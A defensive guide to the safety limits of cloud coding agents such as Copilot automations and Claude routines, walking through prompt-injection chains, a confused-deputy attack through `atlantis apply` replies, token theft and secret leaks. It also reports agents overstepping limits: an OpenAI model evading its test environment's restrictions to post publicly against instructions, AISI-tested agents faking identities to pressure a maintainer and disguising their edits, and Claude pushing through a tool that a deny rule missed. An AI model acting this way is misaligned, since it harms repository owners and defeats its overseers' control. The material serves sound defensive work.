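GitHub calls its scheduled and event-triggered agent tasks "automations". At launch, according to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), they could run hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opened an issue or opened or updated a pull request. In August, according to *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026), GitHub also let them run when someone posted a comment containing text chosen by the automation's creator. Each automation works in one repository, and anyone with write access to that repository can create one. As of September 2026, GitHub offered them only in private repositories and in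 internal ones, which everyone in the same enterprise can see.

Suppose Ana creates two automations for the payments repository, both from GitHub's list of examples. The first labels each new issue as a bug, an enhancement or other. Every night, the second checks main for failing tests, tries to fix them and opens a draft pull request.

GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them, much as a requester's approval doesn't count. This works well for the nightly run, where Ana chose the task and a colleague has to review the result, but less well when someone else's comment supplies the details. Suppose Ana has a third automation that opens a pull request with new documentation whenever someone comments "update the docs", and Ben comments "update the docs and say that refunds round up". Ben could probably approve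 the result, as he could after a follow-up request to `@copilot`.

The creator also selects the automation's tools. The labelling automation needs only the tool that updates labels. A planted instruction to change the refund code would fail because the automation has no tool for pushing, and the worst result would be a wrong label. The nightly automation has to push and open pull requests, so a planted instruction could do much more harm there. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* mentions a "Suggest tools" button that makes Copilot propose tools based on the prompt. Ana should still remove any that the task doesn't need.

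Even adding a label can have wider effects if other software acts on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude copies a change to another branch when a maintainer labels the pull request `needs-backport`. If Copilot's labelling tool also works on pull requests, a misled Copilot automation could add that label and start Claude without a maintainer's request.

By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access. In a private repository, these people might include a contractor or a customer support colleague who can read the code but not change it. An administrator can allow their events by turning off "Only allow automations to be triggered by users with write access" in the repository's Copilot settings. Because this is a repository setting, turning it off for a harmless labelling automation probably turns it off for more powerful ones too.

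This filter checks who caused the event, but that person may not have written the text. If Ben pastes a customer's email into an issue, the event comes from Ben. A help-desk program that files complaints through an account with write access might pass in the same way. A scheduled run has no triggering event to check. If its prompt tells Copilot to go through the day's new issues, Copilot may read some that the filter would have kept from triggering an automation.

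Automations are also hard to supervise. Only the creator of an automation can see it on GitHub, and even the repository's administrators can't. GitHub doesn't store automations in Git, so colleagues can't review changes to the prompt in a pull request. They can see the sessions an automation starts, including the prompt and the logs, but only after the agent has started working.

### When one automation starts another

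An issue or pull request opened by one automation can start the next. GitHub's answer to this is the approval step for CI workflows. Suppose the payments repository admits events from people without write access, and a support colleague files an issue containing a customer's long error log:

1. The log contains a planted instruction to change a test. Ana's automation summarises the issue in a follow-up issue and copies the instruction into it.
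2. The follow-up issue starts an automation of Ben's, which writes a fix, changes the test and opens a draft pull request.
3. GitHub holds the CI run until someone with write access approves it.

Approval interrupts the chain only at the third step, after Ana's automation has started Ben's. Somebody can then read the changed test before it runs with access to CI secrets. The event filter would have helped only at the start. The follow-up issue comes from an automation working for Ana, so Ben's automation would presumably accept it even with the filter on.

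If an administrator has turned off workflow approval, CI runs the changed test as soon as Copilot pushes it. The agent still can't merge its pull request or push to other branches, but neither restriction prevents a running test from reading a secret. When describing automations, GitHub says without qualification that workflows wait for approval, although it explains earlier on the same page that the requirement is optional.

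A team could have turned off approval for automations without meaning to. GitHub introduced the opt-out in March, nearly three months before automations, so a team that used it then was deciding about tasks that somebody had just assigned. The same setting now also covers runs that nobody is watching. GitHub doesn't describe a separate setting for automations, and an administrator can't list the automations affected because each is visible only to its creator. Unless CI has no valuable secrets, the safest option is to turn approval back on before anyone creates an event-triggered automation that can push.

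A chain can also become a loop: an automation that runs whenever a pull request gets new commits might keep triggering itself if it also pushes commits. GitHub doesn't mention a cap on such loops in its description of automations. It bills each run to the automation's creator, so Ana might not notice a loop until she sees her bill.

### Claude's routines

Anthropic launched its equivalent, routines, as a research preview on 14 April 2026, according to the online note *Claude Code Routines*. By November, Anthropic had renamed them cloud scheduled tasks, though the old name still appears in parts of the product. Each one is a saved prompt with selected repositories and connectors, which link Claude to services such as Slack. A timer, a GitHub event or a request from another program can start it.

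A routine acts as its creator. If Ana creates one, her name appears on its commits and pull requests, and its Slack messages come from her account. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so she can't approve the routine's. If her GitHub connection expires, Anthropic skips the routine's runs and turns it off after 72 hours. A former employee's routines should therefore stop soon after the company cuts off that person's access.

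In July, Anthropic said there were "no approval prompts during a run" of a routine. Claude could use every tool in an included connector, even to write to other services, and new routines included all of the creator's connectors unless the creator removed some. Connectors are still included by default, but the statement about prompts was out of date by 12 November. Runs on Anthropic's machines now normally begin in auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Some actions still require a person's approval, as does continuing after repeated blocks, and the run waits until the user answers, even overnight.

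Anthropic also says that when the requester is absent, Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment but not as consent to particular actions during the run. So Ana can't approve actions in advance by writing "I approve everything" in the prompt.

One of the two main ways outsiders' text can reach a routine is through a program that starts a run and sends text along, such as an alert from the company's monitoring system. Anthropic labels this text as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to do so. The label is itself an instruction to the model, so it is weaker than an enforced limit. Claude must also still read the text if its task is to investigate alerts. An attacker might not need a GitHub account. Sending the payments server a malformed request could be enough, if the server writes the request into an error log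 that ends up in the alert.

The other way is through a pull request. GitHub's default ignores people without write access, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar default. The creator can filter pull requests by features such as author, label or draft status. The filters Anthropic listed in July didn't include write access, so Ana would have to name the colleagues she trusts.

These filters became more important between July and November. In July, a run started from the repository's default branch unless the prompt specified otherwise. According to the November documentation, a run triggered by a pull request normally starts from that pull request's latest commit. Claude can also use skills (packaged instructions) from the repository it has cloned, so a pull request might include instructions for Claude along with its code. Anthropic doesn't say whether pull requests from forks can start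 a run, so filtering by author would be sensible in a public repository.

Anthropic's accounts differ on whether later events on a pull request go to the same session. *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the launch post, describes one session per pull request, which also receives later comments and CI failures. According to the July and November documentation, every event starts a separate session. If the launch post is right for some routines, a harmless pull request could pass the filter and start a session that later receives a harmful comment.

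Since nobody watches the runs, Ana has to check them afterwards. A run that Anthropic marks "Succeeded" may not have completed its task, because the label means only that the session ended without reporting a failure. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear in the transcript.

### What happened to the `claude/` setting

Until at least July 2026, a routine could push only to branches whose names began with `claude/`, unless its creator had enabled "Allow unrestricted branch pushes" for that repository. Anthropic had already described the rule and the setting on 12 April, when routines were still called scheduled tasks.

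The setting seems to be gone. In November, Anthropic no longer listed it in the instructions for either form used to create Claude Code tasks on the web. According to the current documentation, Claude pushes to a `claude/` branch "unless your prompt directs it to push to another branch". This matches the wider change in Anthropic's push limits, though Anthropic doesn't announce the removal in those instructions.

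The new arrangement is convenient for a task that maintains a permanent documentation branch, because Ana can name the branch in the prompt. But the old setting was outside the model's control, so a sentence planted in an alert could not have changed it. Now the model normally uses the prefix, though the setting no longer requires it. If a misled run tries to push to the unprotected `release/4` overnight, only auto mode's second model might block it.

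### When a reply works as a command

Claude's auto-fix is also event-triggered, although Ana turns it on for one pull request at a time. It works only if the Claude GitHub App is installed on the repository. GitHub doesn't notify Claude when new commits on main create a merge conflict, so Ana has to ask Claude for help.

Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger programs such as Atlantis. Atlantis runs Terraform, a tool that creates and changes servers according to text files. When a team member types `atlantis apply` in a pull request comment, Atlantis changes the servers to match the files on that branch.

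Suppose the refund fix also enlarges a server, and the company lets Ana use Atlantis but not Ben:

1. Ben comments, "Please correct the server size and then apply it."
2. Claude corrects the file, pushes to the pull request's branch and replies `atlantis apply`. The reply appears under Ana's name, with a label saying that Claude Code wrote it.
3. GitHub notifies Atlantis of a new comment from Ana.
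4. Atlantis checks that Ana may give the command and changes the server.

The label would tell Ben who wrote the reply, but a program that checks only the account name would treat it as Ana's. A program that requires the command to be the entire comment might ignore a reply that includes a label. A homemade workflow that searches for the phrase anywhere in a comment could be triggered even by "don't run `atlantis apply` yet".

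Branch limits don't help here, even if Claude's proxy still enforced its old single-branch rule:

| Limit | Effect on Claude's reply |
| :-- | :-- |
| Single-branch rule | None, because a comment isn't a push, and the earlier push went to the permitted branch |
| Required review on main | None, because Atlantis can act before anyone merges the pull request |
| Repository limit in Anthropic's proxy | None, because the session is allowed to work with this repository |
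| Ana's own permissions | None, because Ana may comment and use Atlantis |

Ben made his request openly, but an outsider could attempt the same thing. Atlantis could reject the command if it came from a stranger's account, but a stranger who persuaded Claude to type it would be using Ana's authority. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. Claude asks the user about ambiguous comments, but that helps only if the model identifies the comment as ambiguous.

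The program that receives the command is better able to stop this. If it requires an approving review before it changes any servers, Claude's reply has no effect until a colleague approves the pull request. The same concern applies to Copilot automations that start from comments, because Claude's reply comes from an account with write access and would presumably pass GitHub's filter. A trigger such as `/copilot-write-docs` is less likely than "update the docs" to appear in Claude's replies by accident.

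## Harms the limits do not prevent

In the Atlantis example, Claude changes a company's servers without breaking any limit on the repository. Agents can cause other harm without breaking the limits too, because the limits mainly control where an agent's code can go and who has to accept it.

The table compares the four threats with the main limits. It assumes that Copilot works in the payments repository with the default settings GitHub described in June 2026, that main requires one approval, and that only people's approvals count. Prompt injection has two rows because an outsider may want to change the company's code or steal it. "Delays" means the harm can't happen until a person has had a chance to refuse.

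| Threat | Only people with write access can instruct the agent | The token covers one repository | The agent can push to one branch | The agent can't approve or merge, and the requester's approval doesn't count | A person must approve CI runs |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Mistake: a wrong refund rule reaches main | No effect | No effect | Delays | Delays | No effect |
| Prompt injection: harmful code reaches main | Delays | No effect | Delays | Delays | No effect |
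| Prompt injection: private code leaks | Delays | Blocks for other repositories | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Insider: Ana merges her own change without a second person | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks | No effect |
| CI: a changed test sends out the deployment key | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays |

The single-branch rule blocks a direct push to main, but the agent can still propose the same code in a pull request, and a colleague may accept it. The entry is therefore "Delays". The write-access rule prevents a stranger's comments from ever reaching Copilot, but Copilot will receive an issue he opens once Ana assigns it.

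CI approval has no effect on the wrong refund rule because a rounding error is safe to run.

The harm in the insider row is that no second person sees the change. Ben might approve a bad change, but he would at least have seen it. The single-branch rule doesn't restrict Ana herself, who can push to unprotected branches from her own computer.

The limits on branches and merging don't protect the deployment key, because the agent can change a test on its own branch and CI can run that test before anyone merges the change.

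For Claude Code on the web in November 2026, every entry in the last column would probably be "No effect", because its pushes start CI just as Ana's would. The entries in the branch column would depend on the rules the company had set on GitHub.

### Leaks of code and secrets

An agent can leak any code it can read if it has some way to send it out. Restricting what it can read is difficult, since fixing a bug may require reading code far from where the bug appears. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* (2026), a tester at an IT company that resells Claude could not limit a session to one folder of a repository, and the whole repository went to the virtual machine. The tester also selected four repositories in the GitHub App's settings but could still start sessions in others, because the connected account had access to them.

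GitHub acknowledges that Copilot could leak code and other sensitive information, by accident or because of malicious input. As protection, it names a firewall that restricts internet access, which is usually used alongside repository limits.

An ordinary push can leak information, because anyone can read a branch in a public repository as soon as the agent pushes it. If the agent has copied a customer's details into a test, keeping the pull request as a draft or refusing to merge it doesn't make those details private again.

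Agents sometimes publish secrets by accident. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in Claude Code settings files across 1,994 public repositories. Claude Code had saved commands that developers approved, including any passwords in them. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that exposed real secrets. Common scanners often missed these secrets because a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent such leaks. The files mostly came from developers' own computers, but a cloud agent could publish a secret in the same way.

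Outsiders can also cause leaks on purpose. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* reports that in May 2025 a security researcher found several ways to make Jules send out private data, and shared them with Google. The routes listed in Willison's *The Summer of Johann* don't involve a push, so a branch limit wouldn't have blocked them.

A narrow credential limits how much an agent can leak. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product from Copilot cloud agent. An issue opened by a stranger in a public repository led the agent to reveal content from a private repository in the same organisation. A token that covered only the public repository would have prevented the leak.

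### Connectors and tokens that users add

Suppose Ana connects Claude to the company's Slack so it can read bug reports. If Claude is misled, it could then post the settlement code in a channel that includes outside guests. GitHub's rules can't stop this, because the message doesn't go through GitHub.

Connectors also bypass some of the limits on the agent's machine. As of November 2026, Anthropic says connector traffic goes through its own servers and skips the session's list of allowed internet addresses. Even with network access turned off, Claude Code can communicate with Anthropic's API, which Anthropic says "may allow data to exit the VM". The user can turn off connectors a task doesn't need.

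A repository can also add tools. In July, Anthropic said cloud sessions load the MCP servers listed in the repository's `.mcp.json` file. A reviewer should therefore treat a change to that file as a change to what later sessions can do. Anthropic checks connectors against its criteria before listing them in its directory, but as of August it said that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server".

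Tokens that users supply can undo the protection of Anthropic's Git proxy. If a user puts a GitHub token in their environment settings, it enters the virtual machine unchanged. If a company shares that environment with all its members, any of them could read the token. A thief who copied it could use it from another computer, where the proxy wouldn't block tags, deletions or requests to repositories outside the session. Only the token's permissions and GitHub's own rules would limit what the thief could do.

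In July, Anthropic had no dedicated store for such secrets and told users not to put credentials in these settings. By November it offered "network secrets", which its proxy adds to requests after they leave the machine, so Claude can use a key without being able to read it. GitHub requests don't use network secrets because the Git proxy already handles those requests.

Hiding a key from the agent protects it from theft, but not from misuse. If a company stored a key that could issue refunds, a misled agent could send money to an attacker without seeing the key. A key that can only look up refunds would be much safer. Every session in the environment can use the stored key, no matter who started the session, and can reach the key's service even if the network settings would otherwise block it.

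### When a rule covers only one tool

The Classmethod tester had also added a rule denying the command `git push`. Claude reported that it couldn't push from the command line but had pushed with a built-in GitHub tool, which the tester hadn't set up. Claude hadn't broken the rule as written, since the rule covered only the command.

In June 2026, Anthropic explained that a deny rule "matches the command as written", so someone who wants to stop all pushes has to cover each tool that can push. Git's pre-push checks also don't run when Claude uses the GitHub tool, so Classmethod suggests a Claude Code hook that covers pushes through both Git and the GitHub tool.

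A rule on GitHub can cover both `git push` and the built-in tool, because both send their requests to GitHub. A proxy can cover both only if it checks both kinds of request. In July, Anthropic mentioned only `git push` when describing its old branch limit, so it is unclear whether the limit also covered the built-in tool.

Sometimes the software doesn't enforce a rule at all. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that companies can run inside CI. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested it with the security settings Google recommended for untrusted input and found that the software didn't enforce a restriction on the agent when the agent ran a command. Google's advisory rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity score. The operator had configured the restriction, so reading the settings wouldn't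 have revealed the flaw, but trying a forbidden action in a test repository might have.

### Flaws that pass review

A colleague can approve a harmful change because it looks reasonable. Snowflake, a data company, merged a change to a CI workflow in one of its public repositories on 18 June 2026. The change let anyone run commands on the CI machine by opening an issue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*. GitHub's security scan had analysed the final version without flagging the problem.

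Five days later, an automated testing tool from the security company Wiz found the flaw and used it to reach data in Snowflake's internal issue tracker. Snowflake fixed the workflow the same day and then replaced the exposed token. It investigated and found no evidence of unauthorised access.

It's less certain that AI caused the flaw. In *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*, Nagli (2026) attributed it to Copilot Autofix, a tool that suggests security fixes, which was listed as a co-author of the commit. But that listing doesn't establish who wrote the faulty part.

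Once someone merges a faulty workflow written by a coding agent, outsiders may be able to start it without the agent doing anything further. Requiring approval for the agent's own CI runs doesn't help at that stage.

### Confirmed vulnerabilities in cloud agents

Researchers have also found flaws in the limits themselves. On 21 May 2025, two days after Copilot's coding agent launched, a researcher reported a gap in its CI approval requirement. According to adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the requirement covered runs that Copilot started, but not runs that other people started with workflows Copilot had written. GitHub closed this gap within two days. In July it fixed a related flaw that could make Copilot work from text the maintainer hadn't seen, and paid the researcher a bounty. Copilot's branch limit wouldn't have prevented the attack, which needed only the agent's own branch.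 A second problem the researcher had reported was still present on 2 December 2025.

The Codex case involved the requester's credential. BeyondTrust, a security company, told OpenAI in late December 2025 about a flaw in how Codex handled input from a repository. The flaw let an attacker steal a GitHub token from the agent's container, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. The token's short life reduced the risk, but the researchers showed that an automated attack could use it before it expired. Restrictions on Codex's own tools wouldn't have helped, because an attacker could use the token without Codex.

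OpenAI fixed all the reported issues. The changes included stricter input checks and tighter token controls, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools': Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex*. The flaw was public by 1 April 2026, when ThaiCERT published *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft*. Anthropic keeps the user's real token outside the agent's machine to limit the damage in this kind of case.

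In another finding, made public in April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got Copilot to reveal four credentials, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. They got past Copilot's filter on sensitive settings, its secret scanner and its firewall. Copilot exposed the credentials through an ordinary push, which the branch limit allowed. The attack began with hidden text in an issue. GitHub's filter should remove such text, so either the filter missed it or the researchers tested a version without the filter.

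GitHub at first called this a known "architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid a $500 bounty. Its security plans from March included narrower access to secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic for GitHub Actions, but Techzine describes these as planned, not completed.

Companies have confirmed similar flaws in related products. Anthropic rated one in its Claude Code Security Review workflow 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and SecurityWeek reports that GitHub patched one involving Copilot in Codespaces. In most of these cases, the researchers targeted credentials instead of trying to make an agent merge its own pull request, possibly because a stolen credential lets an attacker act without the agent's limits.

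Fixing one flaw doesn't always remove the underlying weakness. Meged told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches to its own CI workflow closed the hole he had reported, but that he kept finding new ways to recover secrets. He attributed this to combining decisions that each seemed safe, such as approving a command and then publishing its output, rather than to careless fixes.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

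In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against instructions. The model was designed to work for long periods and was not the commercial Codex product. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post the results only to Slack. But the benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a pull request. The model followed them, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment before opening a public pull request.

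OpenAI closed its pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six successive record submissions cited the pull request, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method spread without anyone at the benchmark merging the pull request, so a ban on merging would have made no difference. A credential or proxy that blocked access to outside repositories might have helped, if the model couldn't get around it.

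After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity and then restored limited access.

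*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more hostile case. The report, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

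In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These were not commercial cloud coding products. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the model makers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and a configuration error made some of the tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

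The incident therefore doesn't show how often Copilot or Claude Code on the web might attack a project, but it is an example of a merge decision working against an agent that was actively trying to influence it. The fake supporters couldn't merge the code themselves, so the agent had to persuade someone who could. But AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

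### Why the limits are still worth having

The best argument for the limits is that they turn many immediate harms into proposals that someone can refuse. If Ana's agent could push to main, a wrong refund rule could reach customers minutes after the agent finished. With the limits, the mistake waits in a draft pull request, and Ben can reject it the next morning before any customer receives the wrong amount.

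The limits also give people more than one chance to stop an attack. An outsider who wants harmful code in main has to get past both Ana, when she assigns the issue, and Ben, when he reviews the result. Either may miss the attack, and there is little good evidence of how often reviewers catch such changes.

Reviewing an agent's changes takes little extra work because the company can use the process it already has for people's code. Review works best against harms that depend on someone accepting a change. Other harms are complete once the agent acts, such as publishing a customer's details or issuing a refund with a stored key. To prevent those, the company has to limit what the agent can read and which services it can use, and it has to do so before the task starts.

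## How administrators configure the limits

Some limits on coding agents are fixed for all customers. Others protect a repository by default, but an administrator can loosen them. The rest apply only after an administrator adds them.

Fixed limits need attention only when the vendor changes them, as Anthropic did with Claude's branch limit. Limits that a colleague can loosen need regular checks, since someone may turn one off and forget about it. Missing rules are the easiest to overlook, because an unprotected branch such as `release/4` causes no visible problem until someone pushes the wrong commit to it.

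### Where the settings are

The first table covers Copilot cloud agent and draws on GitHub's 2026 announcements and its documentation, some of which is undated. An enterprise is an account that groups several organisations, and an AI manager is someone whose role is to manage the enterprise's AI settings. "Nobody" means GitHub describes no setting.

| Control | Type | Default | Who can change it | Location |
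| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Copilot pushes to one branch and can't approve, merge or mark its drafts ready | Fixed | On | Nobody | None |
| The requester's approval doesn't count | Fixed | On | Nobody | None |
| Only people with write access can give Copilot a task directly | Fixed | On | Nobody | None |
| Use of the agent on Business and Enterprise plans | Loosen | Off | Enterprise owners and AI managers, or organisation owners if the enterprise leaves it to them | Enterprise: AI controls > Agents. Organisation: Copilot policies |
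| Approval before CI runs | Loosen | On | Repository administrators | Repository settings > Copilot > Cloud agent > "Require approval for workflow runs" |
| Firewall | Loosen | On | Organisation owners, who by default leave it to each repository | Copilot cloud agent settings |
| Write access needed to trigger an automation | Loosen | On | Repository administrators | Repository's Copilot settings |
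| Approvals by Copilot code review | Loosen | Off | Enterprise, organisation and repository administrators | Copilot code review settings at each level |
| Repositories closed to the agent | Add | None | Organisation owners | Organisation settings > Copilot > Cloud agent > "Repository access" |
| Block on the agent in all the enterprise's repositories | Add | Off | Enterprise owners and AI managers | AI controls > Agents > Copilot Cloud Agent |
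| Ban on automations | Add | Automations allowed | Organisation owners | Organisation settings > Copilot > Cloud agent > "Allow automations" |
| Rulesets | Add | None | Repository administrators and organisation owners | Repository or organisation settings > Rules |

The second table covers other companies' agents. The Claude entries date from November 2026, except those for Claude Tag, which come from its public beta. The Jules entry dates from February 2026, and the Cursor entry is undated.

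| Agent and control | Type | Default | Who can change it | Location |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code on the web: no tags, branch deletions or GraphQL | Fixed | On, on Anthropic's machines | Nobody | None |
| Claude Code on the web: limit on branches | Add | None | The repository's administrators on GitHub | GitHub rulesets |
| Claude Code on the web: internet access | Loosen | "Limited", with package registries allowed | Members for their own environments, Owners for shared ones | Environment selector, or the Cloud environments admin page |
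| Claude Tag: can't start workflows directly or approve held runs | Fixed | On | Nobody | None |
| Claude Tag: repositories it can use | Loosen | None until someone grants them | Owners | The access bundle's Repositories tab |
| Jules: author of commits | Loosen | Jules | Each user | Jules's settings |
| Cursor: criteria of the approval agent | Loosen | Set by the team | Every member on Team plans, administrators on Enterprise plans | Approval agent's settings |

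Owner and Admin are different roles in a Claude organisation, and an Admin can't open the Cloud environments page. An Owner can create a shared environment with a standard list of allowed internet addresses, but Anthropic says administrators can't push an organisation-wide list to every member's own environments. Ana could therefore create a personal environment with broader access and work there.

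GitHub offers Claude and Codex, which isn't in the table, as partner agents that users can run alongside Copilot. According to GitHub, partner agents share Copilot's security protections but have separate policies, so disabling Copilot doesn't disable them. Two versions of Claude could therefore work in the payments repository under different limits. The one that runs on GitHub would have Copilot's protections, while Claude Code on the web would have only Anthropic's and any rules the company had added.

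### How GitHub's layers combine

Suppose the company's enterprise contains two organisations. One holds product code, including the payments and settlement repositories, and the other holds public material such as the customer manual.

An enterprise owner can turn Copilot cloud agent on or off everywhere, turn it on for selected organisations, or let each organisation decide. According to GitHub, an organisation can't override a specific choice made by the enterprise. It can still limit which of its repositories the agent can be used in. For example, if Copilot is on for both organisations, the owner of the product organisation can leave the settlement repository out of "Repository access" so that nobody can use the agent there.

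The enterprise can select organisations by a custom property, a label with a value, such as `agents: allowed`. GitHub's *Enable Copilot cloud agent via custom properties* (2026) explains that GitHub evaluates the property only once, when someone configures the policy. If the enterprise later removed the label from an organisation, Copilot would stay on there.

Most Copilot policies apply to people, not repositories, and come from the organisation or enterprise that gave the user a licence. If a user has licences from two organisations in the same enterprise with different policies, the less restrictive one usually applies. Suppose a contractor pays for her own Copilot Pro plan, on which the cloud agent is on by default, and has write access to a company's payments repository. The company's policy for its own licence holders wouldn't stop her from using Copilot there. GitHub's *Blocking agentic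 features in your enterprise* describes a separate block that also covers people with personal plans or licences from another enterprise. It applies to every repository the enterprise owns, so a company that wants to exclude only a few repositories can use "Repository access" instead.

Policies can also change without anyone noticing. GitHub advises enterprises to regularly review who can edit them and to watch the audit log for changes. GitHub also plans to add a policy that controls whether generally available features are on or off by default. An enterprise that leaves them on by default should check announcements for new agent features.

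### Whether an enterprise can keep workflow approval on

As of 24 November 2026, GitHub doesn't describe any way for an enterprise or organisation to stop repository administrators from turning off the approval required before CI runs. It advises enterprise owners to tell repository administrators in advance which setting they prefer, which suggests that no such control exists.

A lock would most likely be in the enterprise's managed settings, a central file that controls how Copilot's programs behave. In July, GitHub (2026) extended the file to the cloud agent, which now uses only approved plugins and plugin sources. The file can also stop developers from bypassing permission prompts, but only in interactive programs such as the command-line tool. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists all the supported keys, and none covers workflow approval.

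GitHub has built locks for comparable settings. An enterprise can keep Copilot's code review approvals off in all its organisations. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation can turn the firewall on for all its repositories and stop repository administrators from adding allowed addresses. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a lock on the choice of runner, the machine a session uses. GitHub could presumably add a lock for workflow approval.

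Until then, a company can make an unwanted change less likely by giving fewer people the administrator role on the payments repository. To make such a change easier to detect, it can run a nightly script that reads each repository's settings through an API. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot cloud agent repository management* describes this API, which was in public preview. The API's response includes `require_actions_workflow_approval`, which is `true` by default, so the script can report any repository where it is `false`. The script needs only read access to the agent's settings, but it would miss an administrator turning approval off in the morning and back on in the afternoon.

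The workflow execution protections that GitHub previewed in June might be stronger, since they can stop Copilot from starting CI at all. The company would first have to find out whether a person can still run the tests on Copilot's branch, because a rule that left Copilot's code permanently untested would be worse than a daily check.

### Rulesets, code owners and bypass lists

Copilot has to follow rulesets just as people do. If a ruleset requires an approval on every branch that matches `release/*`, GitHub rejects a direct push to `release/4` from Copilot, from a developer, or from Claude using that developer's credential. The pattern also covers release branches that don't exist yet. GitHub also suggests that enterprises consider requiring code scanning results where agents work.

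An administrator can apply one ruleset to many repositories. GitHub recommends giving the repositories where agents work a custom property, such as `agents: yes`, and targeting the ruleset at that property. If somebody enables an agent in a repository but forgets to set the property, the ruleset won't apply there. It would be safer to apply the basic rules to every repository and use the property only for additional rules.

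A ruleset can also require particular reviewers for particular files. A file called CODEOWNERS lists paths and the people or teams responsible for them. With the "Require review from Code Owners" rule on, nobody can merge a change to those paths until an owner approves it. GitHub recommends this for files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. The payments repository could use these lines, where `@payco/platform` is the team that maintains the company's build systems:

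```
/.github/     @payco/platform
/AGENTS.md    @payco/platform
/CLAUDE.md    @payco/platform
/.mcp.json    @payco/platform
```

The first line covers the CI workflows, the instructions for Copilot, and the CODEOWNERS file itself if the company keeps it in that folder. It also covers custom agent profiles, which are files that define specialised versions of Copilot and can give them their own MCP servers. This closes a gap in the managed settings. According to GitHub, the enterprise's list of allowed MCP servers doesn't apply to servers defined in those profiles. GitHub itself suggests using the firewall to block the addresses such a server needs.

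Code owners only control what reaches the protected branch, so CODEOWNERS doesn't replace approval before CI runs. The owner should be a team with several members, so that someone other than the requester can always approve.

A bypass list can undo these limits because it names the people, teams, roles or apps that a ruleset doesn't apply to. Suppose the company adds Ana to the list so that she can repair the payments system at night without waiting for a reviewer. If she connects the same account to Claude Code on the web, her Claude sessions can also push to main without a review, at any hour. The company could instead exempt a separate emergency account that she never connects to an agent. She would have to manage two accounts, but Claude would no longer have the exemption.

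A rule that stops everyone from creating `v*` tags would also stop releases, so the company's release managers have to be on that ruleset's bypass list. The tag rule should be in its own ruleset so that their exemption doesn't extend to main.

### The default permissions of GITHUB_TOKEN

An enterprise can set default permissions for `GITHUB_TOKEN`, such as read-only. According to GitHub, this policy doesn't affect the token Copilot gets for its session, even though Copilot's sessions often run on GitHub Actions.

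Before Copilot begins work, GitHub runs the setup steps in `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which might install the packages the project needs. Because this is a workflow file, its commands get a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with the usual default permissions. Copilot then works with a separate token that GitHub issues for the session.

Copilot can therefore push only to its own branch, whether the default is read-only or includes write access. The default does matter for the setup steps. If they install a malicious package and the token has write access, its installation script might be able to change `release/4` before Copilot has read the task. A read-only token would prevent this.

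A workflow file can override the default, so the payments repository should explicitly request read-only access in its setup file. The CODEOWNERS line for `/.github/` requires the platform team to approve any change to that file before it reaches main.

Sessions can also run in cloud sandboxes, which are faster and lighter. As of November 2026, assigning an issue to Copilot or mentioning it on a pull request always starts a session in GitHub Actions, so the setup file applies to Ana's refund task.

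### A documentation repository without secrets

The company's customer manual is in a public repository. CI checks the manual's links and builds its pages but doesn't publish them. A web server fetches the latest version from main each night, so CI needs no publishing key. Copilot mostly corrects spelling and updates screenshots.

| Setting | Threat it addresses | Cost |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Ruleset on main: one approval, with Copilot's approvals off | Mistakes and planted instructions that would mislead customers | A person has to read even a spelling correction |
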